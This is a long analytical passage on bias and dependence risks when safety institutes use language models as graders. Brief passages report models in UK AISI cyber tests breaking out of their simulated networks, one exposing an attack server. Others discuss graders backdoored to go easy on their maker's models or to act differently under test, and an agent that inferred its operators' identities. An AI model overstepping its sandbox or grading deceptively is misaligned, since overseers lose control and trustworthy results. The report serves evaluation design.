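The own-model bonus applies only when a grader scores its own answers, and the family bonus only when it scores answers from another model in its family. If people rate two answers equally but a grader consistently scores its own higher, the difference counts towards the own-model bonus. A grader that scores all models generously has high leniency but no bonus.

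The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus, while the older Claude models gave themselves almost none and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own maker, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also only about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could decide which scored higher.

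This method is only as reliable as the human scores. The annotators' agreement, adjusted for chance, was a modest 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81 per cent of the time. If graders and people differ in taste, for instance about length, the difference can also appear as favouritism in the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that adjusting for length changed little, and that the results were similar when they replaced the human scores with those of graders from unrelated model families.

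### Answers that a program can check

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, which have right answers and so can be marked without relying on human opinion. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, and they chose their own answers more often.

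Most of this self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right more than 95 per cent of the time when they chose their own answer. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model rarely got a problem wrong. Asking graders to reason at length before giving a verdict made them less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

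These were head-to-head comparisons, whereas an institute usually has a grader check one answer at a time against a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested that arrangement with twelve graders, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Then they counted how often each grader wrongly passed an answer that had failed. Their measure of self-preference is a ratio:

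*rate of wrongly passing one's own failures ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures*

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On the programming tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratio for Qwen's largest model was 0.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. On the simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, nearly every grader's ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above 1.

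GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because its verdicts on the programming tests were right 97 per cent of the time. A ratio of 20 can come from error rates as low as 20 per cent and 1 per cent. GPT-5 also writes good code, so its few failures may be unusually hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the cases by how hard all twelve graders had found them. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the ratio, and an objective rubric evidently does not guarantee impartial grading.

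### Pairs of equal quality

For questions with no right answer, researchers can instead find pairs of equally good answers and see which one the grader picks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

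A grader might choose its own answer because it favours a certain style, whoever wrote it. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues also measured how often each grader firmly chose a given answer when other models had written both, and subtracted this baseline from the rate at which it chose its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43 per cent, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42 per cent, a bias of −23 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral.

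One weakness is that two other models decided which answers were equal. Human experts who sorted a set of deliberately difficult pairs agreed with the models about 80 per cent of the time, so some of the models' decisions may have been wrong. Still, the results vary too much between models to support a general rule that graders favour themselves. Bias can even change direction within one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down here but was too lenient with its own code in the study by Pombal and colleagues. An institute therefore can't assume that a published measure of a grader's bias applies to a different kind of test.

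### From self-preference to family preference

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated family preference by making sure no model judged its own answers. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A grader from each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements.

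The researchers tested for family preference by holding the answers fixed and changing the grader. Yi's answers won 49.7 per cent of their comparisons under the Yi grader and 42.1 per cent on average under the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. So the Yi grader did favour its own family's answers, although it still chose their opponents slightly more often than not. The lift was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, without changing the grader, mostly measures answer quality. That measure had a correlation of 0.95 with quality, and it made Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four, look heavily biased and Yi, whose answers were the worst, look fair.

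In the two-by-two example, this method would give both models a lift of 6 points, because each grader has only one other to compare with. Comparing with the average of three outsiders is more informative, but the outsiders could also be wrong. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts on some of the pairs to their statistical model, and the family effect did not shrink. The human verdicts were noisy, with two annotators agreeing on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed some of the difference in quality.

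The order of the two answers was a bigger problem than favouritism towards models from the grader's own maker. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55 per cent of cases. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any favouritism in them.

Large commercial models seem to favour models from their own maker less consistently. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by people. They compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five large models from different makers, adjusting for the grader's overall leniency. The five included gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may hide some of the bias. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two points too high, but it scored gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, 1.5 points too low. Claude Sonnet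 4.5 overrated GPT-5 by slightly more than it overrated itself.

### How much of the bias is uncertainty

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) raises an objection that applies to much of this research. When researchers look for undeserved self-preference, they select questions that the grader answered badly. The grader probably finds those questions hard, so it may be unsure which of the two answers is right and often pick the wrong one, no matter who wrote it.

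One way to test for self-preference is to replace the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader picks the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring its own work. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54 per cent chance of being the better answer, compared with 34 per cent for other models' wrong answers. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference.

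After repeating the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, Roytburg and colleagues concluded that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The best-known early example, GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries, reversed. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse of two summaries when that summary was its own than when it was another model's.

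The remaining self-preference is concentrated in particular models and tasks. The larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear self-preference on factual questions, though Llama's fell from 65 per cent to 23 per cent. Several models still favoured themselves when following open-ended instructions, translating or answering questions designed to elicit falsehoods. Some samples were very small. Qwen2.5-72B's result in mathematics, for instance, rests on 20 problems because the model got so few wrong.

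*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. To remove the effect of writing style, the researchers had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale without being told whose they were. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others', and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher. But other graders also gave high ratings to the selections of some models that rated themselves highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and left out two graders that put more than 80 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

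The objection is weaker against family preference. Awuni and colleagues compared different graders on the same answers, so hard questions alone would not explain why each family's answers did best under its own grader. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues could hide family preference. If the replacement answer came from a model in the grader's family, subtracting the grader's preference for that answer would remove family preference along with the effect of uncertainty.

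A grader and a target from the same family may well do badly on the same questions. If so, the grader is least reliable where the target makes mistakes, and the target's score comes out too high even if the grader isn't biased towards models from its own maker. Such errors can also arise between models from different makers.

The remedy depends on why a grader favours itself. If it doesn't know the right answer, it can be given one. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong mathematics answer in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. A reference solution may do less to correct a genuine preference, since the graders in the rubric study still favoured themselves when the criteria were explicit.

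### Where a preference could come from

Graders may favour answers from related models because they find the text more predictable. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and Awuni and colleagues found that graders gave each word fragment in a relative's answer about twice the probability they gave fragments in other answers. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because graders might also find good answers more predictable. But in the rubric study, self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to how well graders recognised their own work than to predictability.

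Self-recognition, the explanation that Panickssery and colleagues proposed, has had mixed support. It can't fully explain the favouritism, because graders sometimes favour related models whose work they fail to recognise. But telling a grader that it wrote something affects the score. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection of story ingredients as either the grader's own or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, and their true source made no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

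Labelling a research proposal as the grader's own also raised its ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered its rating for feasibility. An institute can leave the target's name out of the grading prompt, but the transcript may still reveal it, for instance if the target introduces itself. None of these studies tested whether such a clue has the same effect as an explicit label.

A grader can also be related to a model through training data. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher, and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. If the teacher or one of its relatives later grades the student, it may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the teachers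 judge the students against each other.

The score is the amount by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student that won 62 per cent of its comparisons under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other would score 24 per cent. Students of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6 per cent on average. The average fell to 8.9 per cent when the graders were closely related to the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8 per cent when they were more distantly related, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If this pattern holds for newer models, an institute would reduce the bias by choosing a grader from an older generation, but that grader would probably be less capable.

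Like the 12 points in the two-by-two example, the score combines two graders' preferences, so it doesn't show which grader is responsible. Both pairings that involved Gemini scored high, while the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. The bias may therefore come from something particular to Gemini rather than a general tendency of teachers to favour their students.

Shared style appears to account for part of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pairing fell from 17.5 to 9 per cent. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it almost as much. The teachers identified their own students' answers only about as well as chance, but the answers did contain recognisable traces of their source, since a small program trained to tell the three sets of students apart was right 82 per cent of the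 time.

The bias also grew with the share of the teacher's text in the student's training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. A maker's name is therefore an unreliable guide to whether two models are related. If a company trained its model partly on a rival's outputs without disclosing it, an institute could choose the rival's model as an independent grader without knowing about the connection.

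### What a biased grader does to a safety test

No grader in these experiments was asked to look for sabotage or deception, or to judge instructions for making a weapon. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts with potentially harmful requests. Awuni and colleagues tested no closed models. The newest graders in these studies date from April 2026 and rated story ingredients and research proposals. Their makers have since released newer models.

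HealthBench is probably the closest to safety grading, because bad medical advice can hurt people. Graders there overrated their own answers more on criteria about emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. They also overrated them more on negative criteria, which describe a fault and make the model lose points if the fault is present. This is worrying for institutes because a rubric for misconduct consists largely of negative criteria. The finding is a reason to test whether graders overlook misconduct, but it doesn't show that they do, because it comes from a medical benchmark whose reference verdicts came from models.

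Favouritism can make a related model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the institute is testing. Suppose two models each sabotage 50 out of 1,000 tasks, and the grader catches 45 cases by the model from another maker but only 40 by its relative. The institute would report sabotage rates of 4.5 and 4 per cent and might conclude that the relative is safer. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a grader that gives its relative too much credit for coaching a beginner through a laboratory procedure makes the relative look more dangerous than it is. A grader that scores its own family too low, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with itself in the equal-quality test, would make a dangerous model look safer.

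In tests of safeguards, the wording of the rubric can determine whether a generous grader makes the safeguards look weak or strong. They look weak if the grader scores how useful a harmful answer would be to an attacker, and strong if it scores whether the model behaved acceptably.

An institute is also more likely to catch some of these errors than others. Under the tiered testing that UK AISI described in 2024, a worrying automated result leads to manual work by experts, who may find that the grader overrated a dangerous capability. A reassuring result may lead to no further work. Missed sabotage and underrated capabilities are therefore more likely to reach the published report, unless the institute also has people check some of the answers that the grader rated harmless.

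## When the tested company controls the tool: access, changes and confidentiality

Even an unbiased grader can leave an institute dependent on the company it is testing. Most commercial models are *hosted*, meaning they run on servers controlled by the maker or a cloud company, and the institute sends its requests over the internet. The maker can therefore withdraw the model, change it, keep what the institute sends or block some of the requests. The maker's government may force it to do some of these things.

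### Losing access

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government had learned of what Anthropic considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals living in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

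Few customers could have planned for this, because the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had put remote use of cloud software outside export controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft services among those being restored, so customers who reached the models through them had lost access too. A second American supplier would have been only partial protection, because in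 the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic had given about 200 organisations, including the US government, an older model called Mythos Preview, and some kept access throughout the US shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but was refused access after the order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

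Nothing public shows whether the order interrupted any institute's testing. UK AISI had tested both models before their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the models were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether UK AISI's work had suffered. UK AISI's list of its own posts includes none about an interruption. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that testing was unaffected, because the UK government gives no running commentary on the models it is testing, as a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An institute that lost a grader could also have switched to another without announcing it.

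The clearest public case of an institute losing access came later and involved a target model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first, something it had not done with a model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official giving the reason as "Because they're American companies". The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so UK AISI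 presumably couldn't have used it as an evaluator model either.

The buyer's own government can also make a company's models harder to use. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and take on new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI still worked with the company, testing Fable's safeguards that summer, but the designation could make a federal tester hesitate to build its methods around Anthropic's models.

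An institute's main protection against losing a grader is to have another one ready. It must measure the second grader's errors in advance, on the same human-labelled answers it used for the first. This roughly doubles the computing needed for that check but requires no new labels. The institute should also grade the answers in random order. In the earlier example of 9,000 answers from three settings of a target, suppose it grades one setting at a time and loses its grader after 6,000 answers. A different model will then grade the whole third setting, and any difference in that setting's score could come from the change of grader. If the order is random, the second grader will instead grade about a third of the answers from each setting, with no extra grading needed. Only a model on the institute's own machines, such as an open-weight one, is completely safe from withdrawal.

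### A changed grader can look like a changed target

Makers also routinely withdraw models. In November 2024, Anthropic retired Claude v1, one of the graders in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, so outsiders can no longer repeat that part of the experiment.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Makers often sell dated versions alongside a general name that points to the newest one, so an institute that grades under the general name may get a new grader without noticing. Asking for a dated version avoids this, but it may not keep the software around the model from changing. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it added a new *classifier*, a separate program that checks requests for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers any request the classifier blocks. Anthropic notifies the user, but a grading script that collects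 only the scores could easily drop the notice. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. An institute that graded with Fable 5 in early June and again in July might therefore have had a different mix of graders each time.

Suppose an institute runs two generations of a company's model through 1,000 tasks each. The older model breaks the rules in 100 tasks and the newer one in 120. Between the two tests, the maker of the grader updates it, which cuts the share of violations it catches from 90 per cent to 70 per cent. For simplicity, neither version of the grader raises false alarms.

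| | Violations caught by the old grader | Violations caught by the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Older target (100 real violations) | 90 | 70 |
| Newer target (120 real violations) | 108 | 84 |

The institute reports 90 violations for the company's older model and 84 for its newer one. The newer model therefore appears safer, although it breaks the rules 20 per cent more often.

If the institute kept the older target's transcripts, it can have the new grader rescore them, then compare 70 with 84 and find the 20 per cent increase. This works because the new grader misses the same share of both targets' violations. If the newer target's violations were subtler, the comparison would still understate the increase. Regrading is cheap, but the institute needs the target maker's permission to store the transcripts and must keep them secure for years.

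To detect a change to the grader during a test, an institute can keep 500 answers and have the grader rescore them every day. Language models don't always give the same answer the same score, so the institute first has to learn how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. If the grader normally changes 10 of the 500 scores and one day changes 45, the institute should stop and find out why. The 500 should include plenty of dangerous answers, because a new classifier may affect only those. The daily check adds to the cost of a short test and can't restore the old grader, but it shows the institute which scores to discard.

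### What the grader's maker can see

To grade an answer, a model usually needs the question, the answer and the rubric. An institute that uses a hosted grader sends all three to someone else's servers. If the tested company runs the grader, it may already have the questions and answers from running the tested model, but it also gets the rubric and the scores. It could train its next model to satisfy the rubric, or prepare its response to the results before the institute publishes them. If a rival runs the grader, the rival receives secret test questions and an unreleased model's answers, and could train on both.

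Business terms usually rule out the most obvious abuse, which is training on a customer's data without the customer's agreement. OpenAI, for example, announced in March 2023 that it would no longer do this with data sent through its API. Makers may still keep the data for some weeks to look for misuse. Some customers can arrange *zero data retention*, under which the maker does not store their requests after answering them.

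The strongest available grader may have the least suitable terms for confidential work, because the newest models can come with stricter ones. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that the change had real downsides with customers. The problem could be considerable for an institute, because a misuse team is most likely to look at requests about weapons and hacking.

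A court can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would normally have deleted, including data from API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The obligation lasted until September 2025.

Running the model inside a government's own computing environment would give the institute more control. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and the same arrangement could in principle be used to run an evaluator model. The government would have to supply the machines and cleared staff, and it would probably receive new versions later than other customers. The maker would also have to trust the government with the model's parameters. Companies worry about this even with private testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier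 AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, lists model theft among seven security risks of outside evaluation.

Hurel and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an evaluator might do with a developer's secrets. When the institute uses an evaluator model, it also has secrets to protect, and some of the principles they recommend would help. One is data minimisation, which here means sending the grader only the part of the transcript and the rubric line it needs for each score. But a grader without the full context may make more mistakes.

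Removing names from the material is unlikely to be enough. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A hosted red-teaming model working in a similar environment would process such clues on its maker's servers.

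An institute can also check for leaks. Suppose it uses company A's model to grade company B's, but withholds a fifth of the test items from company A and has people grade those answers. When company A releases its next model, the institute tests it on both sets. If the model scores 80 per cent on the items company A could have seen and 65 per cent on the reserved items, while unrelated models score equally well on both sets, the items have probably leaked. With 300 questions and ten attempts at each, experts would have to grade 600 reserved answers, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. The check works only once, because testing company A's hosted model on the reserved items exposes them to company A.

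No institute appears to have published the terms on which it sends test material to an evaluator model, so outsiders can't tell whether institutes usually accept standard data retention, negotiate zero retention or run the model on government machines.

### Blocked requests and special access

A model grading a weapons-related test has to read answers about weapons, and its safeguards against misuse can't always distinguish an institute from an attacker. Claude models have sometimes refused to help UK AISI staff.

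Blocked requests also distort the score, because they are not a random sample. Suppose a target gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are dangerous. The safeguards stop the grader from scoring 80 of the dangerous answers and 20 of the harmless ones, and the grader scores the rest correctly. If the institute drops the blocked answers, it finds 120 dangerous answers out of 900, or 13 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Counting every blocked answer as harmless gives 12 per cent, and counting them all as dangerous gives 22 per cent. The reliable solution is to have people grade the 100 blocked answers, which would take an expert a little over eight hours.

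A maker can also turn off some safeguards for an institute. In July 2026, UK AISI ran cyber tests with the makers' cyber classifiers disabled, in configurations that AISI says are not commercially available. During the tests, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, although the setup did not work. OpenAI (2026) then said it would review how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests to lower safeguards.

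OpenAI had good reason to do so after its model had reached real systems, but the episode also shows how much an institute depends on a maker's consent. The models in this case were the ones being tested, but an institute would need the same kind of permission to use a model without safeguards for red-teaming. The maker can refuse for a sound safety reason, or cite safety when it just dislikes the test, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Tighter security makes a refusal harder to justify, but it costs money and can make the tests less realistic. UK AISI, for example, had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would.

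### How a maker could shape the grader

A company that controls a model's training could deliberately train it to grade the company's own products leniently, or to grade differently when it detects a government test. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, and one that was caught would lose the trust of customers as well as governments.

Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically plausible. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets it off. Research published in October 2025 by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting one by adding material to a model's training data may be easier for attackers than previously believed. It would be easier still for the model's maker, which controls all of the data.

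Unintended influence seems more likely. If a company trains the grader and the target on the same policy about what to refuse, both may treat a borderline chemistry question as acceptable, and the grader will then pass the target's answer for the same reason the target gave it. The grader would pass the same answer from any model, so it could show no preference for its maker's products, but the target would still benefit because its behaviour follows the policy the grader learned. A rubric that lists the prohibited steps reduces this risk more than one that has the grader judge whether an answer was appropriate, but experts have to write it and may not foresee every dangerous answer.

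An institute can make deliberate interference harder by using the public version of the grader rather than one the maker prepared specially for it, because other users of the public version might notice something odd. The institute can also send the same answers through its official account and an ordinary customer's account. If the scores differ by more than the grader's normal variation, the institute may be getting a different service. This check costs little, provided the maker's terms allow it, but the test material could reveal the institute's identity even through the customer account. Choosing a version that the maker finished before it trained the target also helps, though that grader will be less capable. None of these measures would reliably catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears during the checks.

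### Terms an institute could ask for

The contract for an evaluator model can reduce some of these risks, but it can't stop a government from ordering the maker to withdraw the model. The table lists possible terms, which do not come from a published agreement.

| Contract term | Risk it reduces | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice before the maker retires the model | Losing a grader in the middle of a series of comparisons | The maker must keep an old model running and will probably charge for it |
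| A fixed version that includes the classifiers and any fallback model | Unnoticed changes in grading | The institute goes without improvements and security fixes |
| A copy of the model stored with a trusted third party | Scores that nobody can reproduce | The maker risks theft, and rerunning the model requires expensive machines |
| No training on test material, and deletion after grading | Leaked questions, rubrics and answers | The institute can't easily verify deletion, and the maker loses records it uses to detect misuse |
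| No access to the institute's requests for staff who develop or sell models | A company learning a rival's secrets or its own early results | The institute has to trust the company to enforce the barrier |
| Reduced safeguards for named staff during a set period | Blocked requests | The institute needs tighter security, and an accident may end the arrangement |
| A ban on withdrawing access because of an unwelcome finding | Pressure to soften a report | The maker can give another reason |

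An institute may have little power to insist on such terms. If it already relies on a company's goodwill to test unreleased models, it would be asking the same company for a second favour. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to obtain access, but they appear to cover only the model under evaluation. The office would therefore still have to negotiate like any other customer to use one company's model to grade another's.

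## Using a rival's model or a panel of models

The simplest replacement for a grader from the tested company is one from a competitor. It has no family preference for the target, unless one of the two models learned from the other's outputs. The benefit depends on how biased the original grader was. The experiment by Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 3 to 8 percentage points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's anonymous answers to medical questions. Graders placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did, though one of the two was always the grader's own.

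Using a rival's model or a panel may bring almost no gain in tests of behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used models from three makers to grade about 450 transcripts of alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After an adjustment for how each grader used the scale, only 0.01 points of favouritism remained.

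### Do graders mark rivals down?

Using a competitor's model as the grader creates its own conflict of interest, because the competitor may win customers if the institute finds the target unsafe. But low grades don't always help the competitor, since they make the target look safer in a test of dangerous capabilities. To harm a rival reliably, the grader would have to identify both the rival's answers and the purpose of the test. An unintended bias against rivals is more likely, and researchers can measure it.

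Head-to-head comparisons are poor evidence of bias against rivals' models, because a grader that prefers its own family's answers automatically marks down everyone else's. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) instead had models score one document at a time. He used four of his own texts and changed only the filename, which attributed the text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a named person or nobody. Three models scored each version 152 times on a ten-point scale.

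Gemini 4 Argon scored texts with a rival's label 0.175 points lower than unlabelled texts, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored them 0.021 lower, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.279 higher. Most of Gemini's penalty had little to do with rivalry, since it also scored texts labelled as Gemini's own about 0.13 points lower. The effect also varied by document. With a rival's label, Claude scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher but a teaching assignment 0.11 lower.

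*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. The judging models seem to have responded more to each name's reputation than to whether it belonged to a competitor.

Graders can also be biased for or against a maker when the answers are unlabeled. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table shows how many percentage points each grader's scores for a maker's models were above or below the voters' scores, with a tie counted as half a win.

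| Grader (maker) | Anthropic's models | Google's | OpenAI's | Mistral's | Alibaba's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

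The graders from the three American companies did not consistently mark down their rivals' models. GPT-6 Luna rated Anthropic's models far higher than the voters did, and Claude Haiku favoured Google's and OpenAI's models over Anthropic's. All five graders marked down the models from France's Mistral and China's Alibaba. But the sample contained only one model from each, and voters may have liked those models for reasons unrelated to quality.

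*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven biases when models graded image captions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision underrated each other, while DeepSeek-VL2 favoured GPT-4o. So there is little evidence that graders generally penalise rivals, but a particular grader can score a particular maker's models much too high or too low. An institute has to measure the bias for the specific grader and evaluated model it plans to pair.

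### Ways to combine graders

An institute can also use graders from several companies as a *panel*, so that no single company's model determines the score. CAISI does this with three models when it reviews transcripts for cheating.

The simplest method is to average the scores. If one of three graders gives the target 6 points too many and the others are accurate, the average is only 2 points too high. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel out. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade one another. Some overrated their own answers by as much as 90 per cent relative to the other graders, while others underrated theirs by as much as 38 per cent. They then trained a correction that pulled each grader towards the panel's consensus. On a separate set of 100 prompts, the correction raised the graders' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, though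 it could make a very accurate grader slightly worse.

For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the target broke a rule, the panel can take a majority vote. It can also take the lowest score, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did with a GPT and a Gemini grader, so that neither could inflate the result alone. But either grader can still lower the result alone, which is what an institute fears from a rival. Taking the lowest score is cautious when the score measures safety, but it risks understating a dangerous capability.

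Another option is to exclude the grader made by the same company as the target. This is easy with one target but can distort a comparison between several. Suppose companies A, B and C each supply a grader and a target. All three targets deserve 75 points, but A's grader scores 6 points too low, while the other two are accurate. A's target gets 75 from both B's and C's graders. The targets from B and C each get 69 from A's grader and 75 from the other, for an average of 72. A's target leads by 3 points only because A's grader didn't score it. To correct for this, the institute can have all three graders score the same answers from an unrelated model and adjust for the difference in strictness.

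An institute can also send each answer to one randomly chosen panel member. This costs no more than using a single grader, and on average the score has the same bias as the full panel's mean, although it is noisier. Each grader's maker sees only a share of the answers, which limits what it can learn about a rival's unreleased model.

### Why three graders are not three opinions

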